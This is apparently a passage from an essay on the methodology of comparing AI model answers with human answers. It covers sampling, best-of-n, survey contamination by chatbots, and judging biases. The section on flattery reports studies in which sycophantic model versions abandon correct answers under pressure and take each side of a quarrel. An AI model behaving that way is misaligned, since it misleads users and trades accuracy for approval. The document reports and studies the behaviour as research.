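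The human group was 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists. They worked alone on the 56 most recent cases, using the same text interface as the AI. They had no time limit per case, but the researchers asked them to complete as many as possible during the study period. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

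| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Microsoft's system, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors' figures cover only the 56 recent cases. The AI systems were tested on all 304 and tended to do better on the 56, so the difference in cases does not explain their lead over the doctors.

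Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. This was reasonable, because the original cases are online and a search could have found the answer. In practice, though, a doctor can look up a rare disease, ask a colleague or send the patient to a specialist. The ban also cuts doctors off from most of the medical literature, while a model can still use what it learned in training.

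Microsoft's system also had something like a team, with one language model playing five doctors, including one who proposes diagnoses and one who argues against the leading candidate. Its most accurate version runs several of these panels and combines their results. The paper raises the question of whether AI should be compared with single physicians or with hospital teams. But teamwork can't explain most of the gap, because plain o3 scored 78.6% without any panel.

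It is hard to say how much better the doctors would have done with their usual resources. They would have to quadruple their score to match the best system. A large improvement seems possible, because 11.8 minutes is a short time for a case that a leading journal chose for its difficulty. A better experiment would use unpublished cases, so there would be no need to ban searching. It could give some doctors a medical library, some a specialist to consult and some neither, to measure how much each resource helps.

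The study supports the claim that, on exceptionally hard cases, these systems beat generalists who work alone, quickly and without references. Nori and colleagues call the doctors' score a first approximation. They also note that every patient in the test had a serious illness, so the test could not measure how often the AI would diagnose disease in healthy people.

### The best professionals

To claim that a model beats the best people in a field, researchers need to identify those people by something other than their scores on the test. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their persuasion study by including world championship debaters. Picking the highest scorer from an ordinary group is a weaker method. For example, the best of Microsoft's 21 doctors got 41% of the diagnoses right. If every doctor had a 20% chance of solving any case and attempted 36 cases, which was the average, the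 best score would be about 33% through luck alone. The 41% suggests that the doctors did differ in skill, but it probably overstates how well the best of them would do on new cases.

Top professionals are scarce and expensive, so researchers are tempted to use only a few or to ask for little of their time. A leading specialist given ten minutes may produce a worse answer than an ordinary one given an afternoon. If the claim is about the best that people can do, researchers should let the experts use their own tools, consult anyone they like and take as long as they would for a paying client. Paying partly by quality also helps, because a flat fee per answer rewards speed.

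### How conditions can reverse a result

A dispute over simple reading comprehension shows how much a small change in conditions can matter. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with 400 people recruited through Prolific, using 40 short puzzles. One puzzle describes who avoided whom among five people, then asks whether Franck avoided anyone. Each person answered 20 puzzles three times, and the median session took 13.4 minutes, or about 13 seconds per reply. People got about 90% right and outperformed the models.

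In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) suspected that people had done so well because they could look back at the statement after reading the question. They registered their plan in advance and gave the same puzzles to 120 people on Prolific. Half saw the statement and question together. The others saw the statement first and could not return to it once the question appeared.

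| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| People who could not reread | 73.0% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| o1 | 100% |

GPT-4 scored about four points below the people who could reread the statement and eight points above those who couldn't. Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural, because people mostly reread a sentence when they haven't understood it. That version suits a claim about how well people understand a sentence the first time, as they must in conversation. But a model has the whole statement available while it answers, so hiding the statement puts only people at a disadvantage. For a claim about the quality of written answers, people who can reread seem the better comparison group. The choice no longer affects whether the best model scores higher than people on these puzzles, because o1 got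 every one right.

There was also disagreement about what counts as a correct answer. In 40% of the puzzles, the question was about an action that people often return, such as kissing, hugging or greeting. According to the answer key, if Mary kissed Alice, then Mary was not kissed, though many readers would guess that Alice kissed her back. People and the weaker models made more mistakes on these puzzles.

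Goldberg and colleagues found a similar problem with seven sentences that Dentella and colleagues had used to illustrate models' grammatical mistakes. The 120 participants disagreed with the expected verdict on most of them. For instance, they tended to accept "More people have been to Russia than I have", which experts count as ungrammatical. When the researchers asked GPT-4o how professional linguists would rate similar sentences, it matched the expected verdicts on five of the seven. A researcher therefore has to decide whether to use the judgments of ordinary speakers or linguists as the standard, and tell both the model and the participants which one to apply.

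Time limits can also reverse a result. If people get 50% of a set of questions right in five minutes and 70% in an hour, a model that gets 60% does better than people given five minutes but worse than people given an hour. Both results may be useful, so it is better to test people at two or three time limits than to argue over which one is fair.

### When participants secretly use AI

Human answers collected online now have a further problem, which is that some of them come from a chatbot. Let $c$ be the share of participants who submit AI answers, and let $A_C$ be the average quality of those answers. If the rest of the group has an average of $A_H$, the researcher will measure

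$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1 - c)A_H + c\,A_C$$

Suppose people average 60, the tested model averages 80, and 30% of participants paste in answers from that same model. The human average will appear to be 66, and the model's lead will shrink from 20 points to 14. As long as the participants' AI is no better than the tested model, the pasted answers can shrink the model's lead but can't reverse it. A better AI can make the tested model appear to lose. For example, a model that averages 65 beats people who average 60, but if 30% of them use a chatbot that averages 90, the human average will appear to be 69.

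Estimates of how often survey participants use AI vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys with a total of 250 participants and found AI use ranging from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Stanford's business school describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which nearly a third reported using language models in some of their survey work. The researchers had promised that admitting it would not affect anyone's eligibility for future studies. Many of these people used AI only sometimes, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of all answers come from AI. But 40% of the participants had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours, so they may not have answered each one carefully.

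*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) points out that participants may use a model innocently, to translate the instructions or improve their own wording. Such help may matter little in a comparison of factual knowledge, but it could ruin a comparison of writing quality.

Suspicious answers can also come from old-fashioned bots, simple programs that fill in forms with rubbish. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a researcher called Gordon describes survey responses that a detection method had flagged as non-human and that probably came from such bots. These bots have the opposite effect to chatbots on a comparison, making the model look better than it should. If a tenth of the "people" are bots that score 10, a true human average of 60 will appear to be 55.

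Gordon's team also gave the survey to three AI chatbots, which outperformed people on nearly all the measures of data quality. This is a problem for researchers who rely on attention checks, which are easy questions used to catch people who aren't reading. Dentella and colleagues, for example, told participants that a door was red and then asked whether it was red. Any current chatbot would pass, so a check like this removes careless people and crude bots but not AI answers.

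Researchers can instead look at how the answer was entered. A person who composes an answer usually pauses, deletes words and goes back to change things, while pasted text appears all at once. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool that uses keystroke records. Its developers applied it to three Prolific studies with 928 participants in 2025. Xu and Malkin also recommend keystroke records, along with instructions and questions aimed at an AI rather than a person. For instance, a researcher could hide a line in the question that people won't see but will copy into a chatbot with the rest of the text.

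All these methods make mistakes. Someone can read a chatbot's answer and type it out by hand. Prolific warns researchers that home-made checks of typing speed wrongly flag fast typists and people who work from notes. Removing those people could lower the human average if they tend to write better answers. Xu and Malkin also tried asking participants not to use AI and disabling copy and paste. These measures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data, perhaps because some participants write less when they can't use a chatbot.

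A detector can clean up a sample only if most participants answered without AI. Suppose it catches 80% of AI users and wrongly flags 5% of honest participants. If 100 of 1,000 participants use AI, it will flag 80 of them and 45 honest people, and AI users will make up only about 2% of those who remain. If 800 use AI, it will miss 160, who will make up 46% of the remaining group. Researchers should always report the result both with and without the flagged answers, since a conclusion that depends on removing them is fragile.

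The safest option is to have people answer in a supervised room, which costs more and limits who can take part. Another is to use answers from before chatbots became common. The physicians' replies that Ayers and colleagues collected date from October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, so it is very unlikely that a chatbot wrote them. But old public answers may be in newer models' training data, so researchers would have to check for that instead.

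For some claims, the comparison group should be allowed to use AI. Many professionals now consult a chatbot as they would a reference book, so a group that has to work without one no longer represents how they normally answer. Researchers could test one group without AI, to see whether the model answers better than people do on their own, and another with AI, to see whether people still add anything to the model's answers.

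## Drawing the answers to be compared

A researcher who has chosen the questions and the people still has to decide how many answers to collect for each question, and which of them to count. Imagine asking a model for the largest desert on Earth. It answers "the Sahara" half the time, "Antarctica" 30% of the time and "the Gobi" 20% of the time. Antarctica is right, because what makes a desert is dryness rather than heat. The model's expected score on this question depends on what the researcher keeps:

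| What the researcher keeps | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One answer | 30%, though the actual score will be 0 or 100% |
| The average of many answers | 30%, with little left to luck |
| The most common of many answers | close to 0%, because it will nearly always be the Sahara |
| The best of four answers, chosen by someone who knows the right one | 76% |

The first two rows both estimate the quality of a typical single answer, which is the right measure for a claim about average answer quality. One answer per question is often enough if there are many questions, since good and bad luck largely cancel out. With few questions, it helps to collect several answers to each. Artificial Analysis asks each model the 3,000 questions in its AA-Omniscience test once, but runs the 40 hard physics questions from CritPt v2 five times.

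A model's most common answer to a question shows which answer it is most likely to give. This can be used only where answers can match exactly, as with multiple-choice questions or sums but not essays. Using the most common answer can raise or lower the model's score, depending on whether that answer is right.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest answer. Before the sampler picks a token, the model gives every possible token $i$ a score $z_i$. The probability of picking it at temperature $T$ is

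$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Dividing the scores by a $T$ below 1 widens the gaps between them, so the token with the highest score gets more of the probability. Raising each temperature-1 probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the same probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities of the three desert answers, treated here as single tokens, are proportional to $0.5^2$, $0.3^2$ and $0.2^2$.

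| Temperature | Sahara | Antarctica | Gobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives its most likely answer every time. This makes it always wrong on this question, where the most likely answer is the Sahara, and always right on a question where the most likely answer is correct.

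The way a model chooses its tokens can greatly change its score. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested a small, one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. It got 42.3% right when it always chose the most likely token, but only 21.4% when it sampled at temperature 1. Testing one model the first way and another the second way could easily lead someone to rank them in the wrong order.

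Researchers often can't control the temperature of the newest models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) requested temperature 0 from 105 models and found that 47 of them kept giving answers as varied as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature setting from their requests unless they have switched reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow. Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Researchers therefore can't safely assume that a model would always give the same answer at "temperature 0". For claims about everyday use, the default setting is usually better anyway, because chatbot users rarely change it.

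### Best-of-n

Best-of-n means drawing $n$ answers to a question and keeping the one that a selector rates highest. The selector can be a person, a program or another model. If each answer has probability $p$ of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them is right is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 4$, this is $1 - 0.7^4 = 0.76$. At a temperature of 0.25, the desert model answers Antarctica only 11% of the time, and the probability falls to 0.38.

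A model that averages 30% right across a whole test will usually have a right answer among four tries on fewer than 76% of the questions. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the formula to each question separately and then averages the results. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on half the questions and never right on the other half. Its average is still 30%, but four tries include a right answer on only 49% of the questions, because more tries don't help with the other half.

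For answers that can be better or worse rather than right or wrong, suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ answers then has an average quality of $\mu + m_n\sigma$, where $m_n$ depends only on $n$:

| Number of answers | Average lead of the best one over the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
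| 100 | 2.51 |

The lead keeps growing, but slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an upper limit of $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations.

Now suppose that a model and a person are equally good, both with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. If a researcher keeps the best of four model answers and compares it with the person's only answer, the model will average 70 and the person 60, even though the model's typical answer is no better. The model will also win 80% of the comparisons, because the best of five equally good answers is equally likely to be any of them, and the model wrote four. Even a model with a mean of 52 would average 62 and so score higher than the person.

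The number of tries can change whether one model does better than another. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test on laboratory procedures, found no significant difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 on one try, but Kimi K3 was clearly better when the best of ten answers counted.

### Why the selector matters

These gains all depend on the selector recognising the best answer. If its ratings and the true quality both follow a normal distribution and correlate at $r$, the expected gain shrinks to $r\,m_n\sigma$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the gain, and a correlation of zero eliminates it.

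Hou measured how quickly the gain disappears when the program choosing the answers makes mistakes. The small model answered 512 mathematics problems 32 times each, and the program chose one of the 32 answers to each problem by checking them against the answer key. Hou then reversed a share of the program's verdicts at random.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| A single try | 20.9% |
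| Most common of 32 answers | 45.5% |
| Perfect selector | 77.2% |
| Selector with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Selector with 30% reversed | 28.7% |
| Selector with 50% reversed | 21.1% |
| Selector that checked only the format | 21.3% |

Reversing 10% of the verdicts lowered the score by 24 points. To see why, suppose only one of the 32 answers to a problem is right. The selector will probably accept it, but will also accept about three of the 31 wrong ones, with no way to distinguish the right one from the others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that a selector that sometimes accepts wrong answers performs almost as well as a perfect one when there are few tries, but that its accuracy levels off below 100% as tries increase. If the model is right 30% of the time and the selector errs 10% of the time in both directions, four tries give 65% instead of 76%, and unlimited tries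 give 79% instead of 100%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that when a selector rates answers on a scale, quality can fall if $n$ gets too large. A larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that the selector overrates.

When the answers hardly differ, a selector can help little and may do harm. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) drew five answers from an open model to each question on the science test GPQA Diamond, and all five were identical for 87.5% of the questions. A perfect selector would have raised the score by about three points. A language model acting as selector corrected 5 of the 18 wrong first answers that it could have corrected, but replaced 15 right first answers with wrong ones.

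When researchers use the answer key to pick the best of several answers, the result shows whether the model produced a good answer among them. Users benefit only if they can recognise a good answer too. A programmer can run tests on four versions of a program and keep the one that passes, but someone who asks four times about the largest desert and gets the Sahara twice can't test the answers this way.

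### Matching the tries on both sides

The simplest fair comparison is between one model answer and one human answer. GDPval sampled three model answers per task, but experts judged each one separately, so the extra samples made the average more precise without giving the model extra chances. Kelly and colleagues likewise gave separate scores to the four people who attempted each question. Counting a question as solved by "people" whenever one of the four got it right would have been misleading.

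A person who writes three drafts and sends the best one has given one answer, and so has a model that considers several approaches in its hidden reasoning before it replies. Some products, such as OpenAI's "pro" mode, do more of this work for each final answer. Researchers can fairly compare such a product's output with one person's answer as long as the product chooses without access to the answer key or the raters' scores, though the result then describes that product at that price.

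If the claim is about the best of several answers, both sides need the same number of tries and the same selector. Comparing best answers instead of single answers can change the result, because the side whose answers vary more gains more. Suppose a model's answers to a question average 70 with a standard deviation of 4, and people's average 64 with a standard deviation of 12. The model leads by six points on single answers, but with the best of four on each side, the model averages about 74 and people about 76. The single-answer comparison is more relevant to an employer who wants one report from one source, and the best-of-four comparison to someone running a slogan contest.

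### Selected and missing human answers

Human answers taken from the internet have often already been selected for quality. On a forum where readers vote, the top answer in a thread with ten replies is the voters' best-of-10 pick. If votes tracked quality perfectly, it would be 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical reply. The real advantage is probably smaller, since early replies collect more votes and funny replies may get more votes than accurate ones. A researcher who compares these top answers with single model answers gives the people extra chances. That is fair when testing whether a model answers better than the best reply on a forum, but to compare the model with the average person who replies, the researcher needs a random reply from each thread.

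Other questions get no reply. Suppose people answer 60% of the questions on a forum, with an average score of 70, and a model answers all of them, with an average of 65. People score higher than the model if the researcher ignores the unanswered questions. If no reply counts as 0, because the asker got no help, the human average falls to $0.6 \times 70 = 42$, far below the model's. To find out how well people would have answered the remaining questions, the researcher has to recruit people to answer them. Without those answers, the human average could be anywhere from 42, if they would all have scored 0, to 82, if they would all have scored 100.

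Unanswered questions are unlikely to be typical, because people may skip a question that is hard, dull or badly written. Ayers and colleagues compared a chatbot with physicians only on questions that a physician had answered, so their result doesn't cover the questions that physicians skipped.

Recruited participants also leave some questions unanswered. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people and models could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Several models ranked below one person but above the other 72. No one had annotated the whole set, so the study also scored the best models on only the questions the winner had annotated. This removes any advantage from easier questions, but the winner is still the best of 73 people.

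*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) handled gaps in another way, by keeping only prompts that at least three people had answered. Measuring how much human answers differ requires several answers per prompt, but the results describe only prompts with at least three.

### Many answers from one model are not many respondents

A hundred answers from one model vary much less than answers from a hundred people. Davey and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open models, using 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

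| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which might have made them look more alike. But when the researchers compared the wording directly and cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap in similarity barely changed. They defend comparing one model with several people by arguing that most people hear from many others but consult the same model.

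Raising the temperature doesn't remove the effect. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that at temperature 1, the average similarity among a model's answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. At temperature 2, with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers were that time is a river, and most of the rest were that it is a weaver.

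Using several models adds limited variety, because different models often give the same answer. Parikh asked the 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree. "Oak" made up 95% of the tree replies, but only 31% of people gave it as their first answer. Across 14 categories, with one vote per model, the models' most common answer took 75% of the votes and the people's took 34%. The procedures differed, since the human figures come from American undergraduates who listed as many examples as they could around 2004. A broader group of people would probably have varied even more. The result also depends on how researchers measure variety. In *SlopBench* (2026), every model scored higher than the human texts on linguistic diversity.

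Models also repeat their mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. If the errors of any two answers correlate at $\rho$ across the questions, $n$ answers are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

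independent ones. For two answers from the same model the correlation was 0.906, so thirty answers were worth 1.1. Averaging thirty reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas errors that cancelled out on each question would have reduced it by at least 74%. Letting copies of a model debate for three rounds brought their answers closer together but left the shared error where it was. For two different models the correlation was 0.591, which makes thirty answers worth about 1.65.

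Larger models share errors as well. When 15 models took a test on Colombian law, the ones that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

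People share misconceptions too, and many of them would also say the Sahara. But people differ in what they have read and done, and two draws from the same model don't differ in that way. Thirty answers from a model to one question give a good estimate of how it does on that question, but they can't replace answers to thirty different questions, and nobody should describe them as thirty respondents.

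### Settings to report

The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Hou's small model got 0.08% of the mathematics problems right when the prompt only described the expected format, and 18.3% when it also included three worked examples. That model had not been trained as a chatbot, so the gap will usually be much smaller with a commercial chatbot. Small changes in wording still matter. Parikh found that "diamond" made up 30% of the replies to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the prompt asked for "a precious stone". The people and the model should get the same instructions, and the researcher should write them before seeing any test answers.

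Reasoning effort controls how much hidden work a model does before it replies. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", and the default differs between models. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, reasoning is always on in those two models. A study that reports only a model's name therefore omits something comparable to how long a person spent on the question. Effort also affects how varied the answers are. Parikh could switch reasoning off in 25 models, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on.

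Tools such as web search and calculators need the same treatment, with a list of what each side could use. Length limits are easier to overlook. OpenAI's output limit includes hidden reasoning, so a model can run out of tokens before it writes any visible text. The company suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Fortuna and Bertalanič allowed 1,024 tokens and had to exclude one model because it hit the limit on most of its answers. Scoring a blank reply as 0 would have reflected the token limit rather than the model's ability. Both sides should get the same target length for the visible answer, such as 200 words, because models tend to write much more than people when nobody asks them to be brief.

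### A sampling plan

For a claim about average answer quality, the following plan avoids most of these problems.

1. Record the exact model version, the dates, the prompt, the reasoning effort, the tools and the length limit. Leave the temperature at its default and say so. Try the settings on a few practice questions that are not in the test.
2. Spend the budget on questions before repeats. With enough money for 600 model answers, 200 questions with three answers each will usually be more informative than 20 questions with thirty each.
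3. Ask each time in a new conversation. A request for three answers at once is a different task, and Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found that it produces more varied answers than separate requests do.
4. Get answers to each question from at least three different people. Assign the questions at random, so that people can't choose the ones they like.
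5. Score every answer from both sides. Never keep only the best one, and never drop a refusal, a blank or a cut-off reply without reporting it.
6. Count the missing answers on each side. Report the result for the questions that both sides answered, and again with each missing answer scored as 0.
7. Report any best-of-n result separately, with the same $n$ for people and model, the same selector, and a selector that has no access to the answer key.

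## Judging the answers

The simplest way to score model and human answers is to mark them against a known answer. This suits questions with one short right answer, such as "What is the largest desert?", and two markers will rarely disagree. But an answer that just says "Antarctica" gets the same mark as one that also explains how an icy place can be a desert.

For longer tasks, the researcher can list what a good answer must contain and count how many of these criteria each answer meets. A list for a complaint email might include the order number, the fault and the remedy the customer wants. This works well when people agree on what the task requires. Because the choice of criteria affects the scores, the researcher should write the list before seeing any answers. The list can also miss qualities such as tone, so a rude email could still meet every criterion.

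When quality is a matter of degree, as with an essay, raters can mark each answer on a scale. The marks show how much two answers differ in quality, but a 7 from a strict rater may indicate a better answer than a 9 from a generous one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight language models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model mark and rank all eight answers to every question. GPT-5.6 Terra marked every model's answers strictly. On a scale from 0 to 5, it marked its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other models did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. Such strictness largely cancels out if every rater marks both model and human answers.

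Raters can also pick the better of two answers. This is often easier than giving each one a mark, but it doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. The lowest-ranked model in the doctors' questions study came first in only 0.3% of rankings but still earned about two-thirds of the available marks. Choices are enough to measure win rates but not average answer quality, which requires marks. Asking for both adds little work, since the rater has already read the answers.

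### Who should judge

Specialists notice mistakes that other readers miss. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared how experts, paid online workers and two AI judges (language models used in place of human raters) rated summaries. One criterion was consistency, or whether the original text supports what the summary says. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the workers' agreement with the experts on consistency was −0.35, and one AI judge's was 0.65. The workers also gave similar ratings on all four criteria, as if they were rating a general impression.

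Ordinary readers can miss problems of tone too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at conversations in which experts considered the reply to a person in distress dismissive. In 48% of them, at least one online worker thought the reply validated the person's feelings or showed understanding.

This doesn't make specialists the best raters for every purpose. A dermatologist can judge whether advice about a rash is safe, but a patient can better judge whether other patients will understand it. A study that uses both groups should report their ratings separately. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 63 of the 72 comparisons for each author came from general readers and nine from readers with a graduate degree in creative writing. With that mix, if 60% of general readers but only 20% of trained readers preferred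 the AI's prose, the pooled figure would be 55%, which would hide the trained readers' opposite preference.

The people who asked the questions know best what they wanted. On Compar:IA, a website backed by the French government, visitors ask their own questions, get answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. But people often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a mistake. *compar:IA* (2026) also warns that some visitors don't read both answers carefully, and that a model may gain votes by replying faster.

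A vote shows which answer someone preferred, which may not be the correct one. Models that win more votes do tend to score higher on tests of correctness. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) ranked 32 models by their votes on Compar:IA and compared the order with their scores on the science test GPQA Diamond. The rank correlation was 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. Even a relationship this close across models is little evidence that the winner of any one vote was right. A study that claims a model is more accurate should have someone check the facts separately, and report how often raters preferred an answer that contained a serious error.

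### Length and formatting

Zilinskas and colleagues also measured what the winning answers looked like, using 137,293 French-language votes. They extended the Bradley-Terry model of head-to-head results by adding the differences in style between the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models. $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers in feature $f$, such as length or the amount of bold text, and $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Setting every $\Delta_f$ to zero gives the chance that model A would win if both answers had the same style.

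An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, after allowing for the other features. For two equally strong models, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 52.6%. An answer that was one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8% higher odds. These effects are small for a single vote, but a model that formats heavily benefits in every vote. Adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, with GPT-5.3 rising 43 places and gpt-oss-120b falling 48.

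A longer answer may win because it is more complete, and headings can make an answer easier to use, so the adjusted ranking should not be treated as the true one. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven tests of ability, adjusting for formatting slightly reduced the agreement on all seven, though each difference could be due to chance. They recommend publishing both rankings.

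AI judges also tend to favour long answers. In the rankings of the doctors' questions, doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places higher out of eight. Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and others in which long answers still got high scores when paired with unrelated questions. The preference for length varies a good deal between judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in four languages, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models favoured them slightly less than people did.

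One remedy is to recalculate the win rate using only pairs of similar length. *MeditronFO* (2026) did this for medical models that an AI judge had compared with the general models they were built from. One medical model won 75.3% of all comparisons, but only 59.5% of those in which the two answers were within 20% of each other in length. The drawback is that very few pairs were that close. Training a judge to ignore length can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, and found that some whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers now favoured short wrong answers over correct ones. These drawbacks are another reason to give people and models the same length limit before they write.

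### Confident tone

The answer "definitely the Sahara" may seem more knowledgeable than "probably Antarctica". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on models that sound surer than they should, and not only in English.

Raters need the correct facts in front of them, or confidence will probably earn marks that it doesn't deserve. Researchers can also ask both sides to state how likely their answer is to be right, and score that number as well. If $c$ is the stated probability, and $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a common scoring rule is

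$$s = 1 - (c - o)^2$$

Someone who is 95% sure of the Sahara scores 0.10, and someone who is 60% sure scores 0.64. For Antarctica, the scores would be nearly 1.00 and 0.84. Confidence therefore raises the score only when the answer is right. To measure the bias, a researcher could write a confident and a hesitant version of the same answers and show each version to different raters.

### Flattery

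People tend to give higher marks to answers that take their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering model's replies 9% higher in quality than those of a less flattering one, and said they would be more likely to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

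Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether accuracy and approval can diverge. They made three versions of GPT-5.4-mini by instructing it to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering, and kept an ordinary version without such instructions. A simulated user first pressed each version to accept wrong answers. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated it out of 5.

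| Version | Correct after pressure | Finding from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | No significant difference from ordinary |
| Very flattering | 8.7% | No significant difference from ordinary |

The average rating for respect was 3.66 for the objective version and 4.47 for the very flattering one. The discussions were about opinions and the accuracy test used other questions, so the ratings don't show that people preferred wrong answers. The objective version may also have sounded colder. But a researcher with only the ratings would have ranked the most accurate version last.

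But too much flattery can lower a model's ratings. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about a thousand people written accounts of conflicts, with AI replies that ranged from critical to gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the praise became heavy. Perhaps people notice flattery more easily on a questionnaire than in their own conversations.

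The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the asker rate the answer. Researchers can also test for flattery without ratings by describing the same quarrel to the model once from each side. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 quarrels. The ordinary version told both sides they were not in the wrong in 24.6% of the quarrels, and the very flattering version did so in 62.7%.

### Order of presentation

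Some AI judges favour whichever answer comes first. *PRIMEAPE* showed judges each pair in both orders and asked which answer was better overall. In 16.4% of comparisons the judges picked whichever answer came first both times, and in 5.4% they picked whichever came second both times. The French voters showed no such preference, as the model whose answer appeared first won 49.94% of their votes.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 20% of comparisons, and prefers the model's answer in 70% of the rest. If the model's answer always comes first, its measured win rate will be $0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 100 = 76\%$. If it always comes second, the rate will be 56%. Putting the answers in random order favours neither side, but the resulting 66% is still closer to 50% than the 70% an unbiased judge would give. It is better to show an AI judge every pair in both orders,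 count a win only when the verdict stays the same, and count the rest as ties. The number of changed verdicts then shows how much the order matters. Human judges would remember a pair when they saw it again, so for them a random order is usually enough.

### Beliefs about the source

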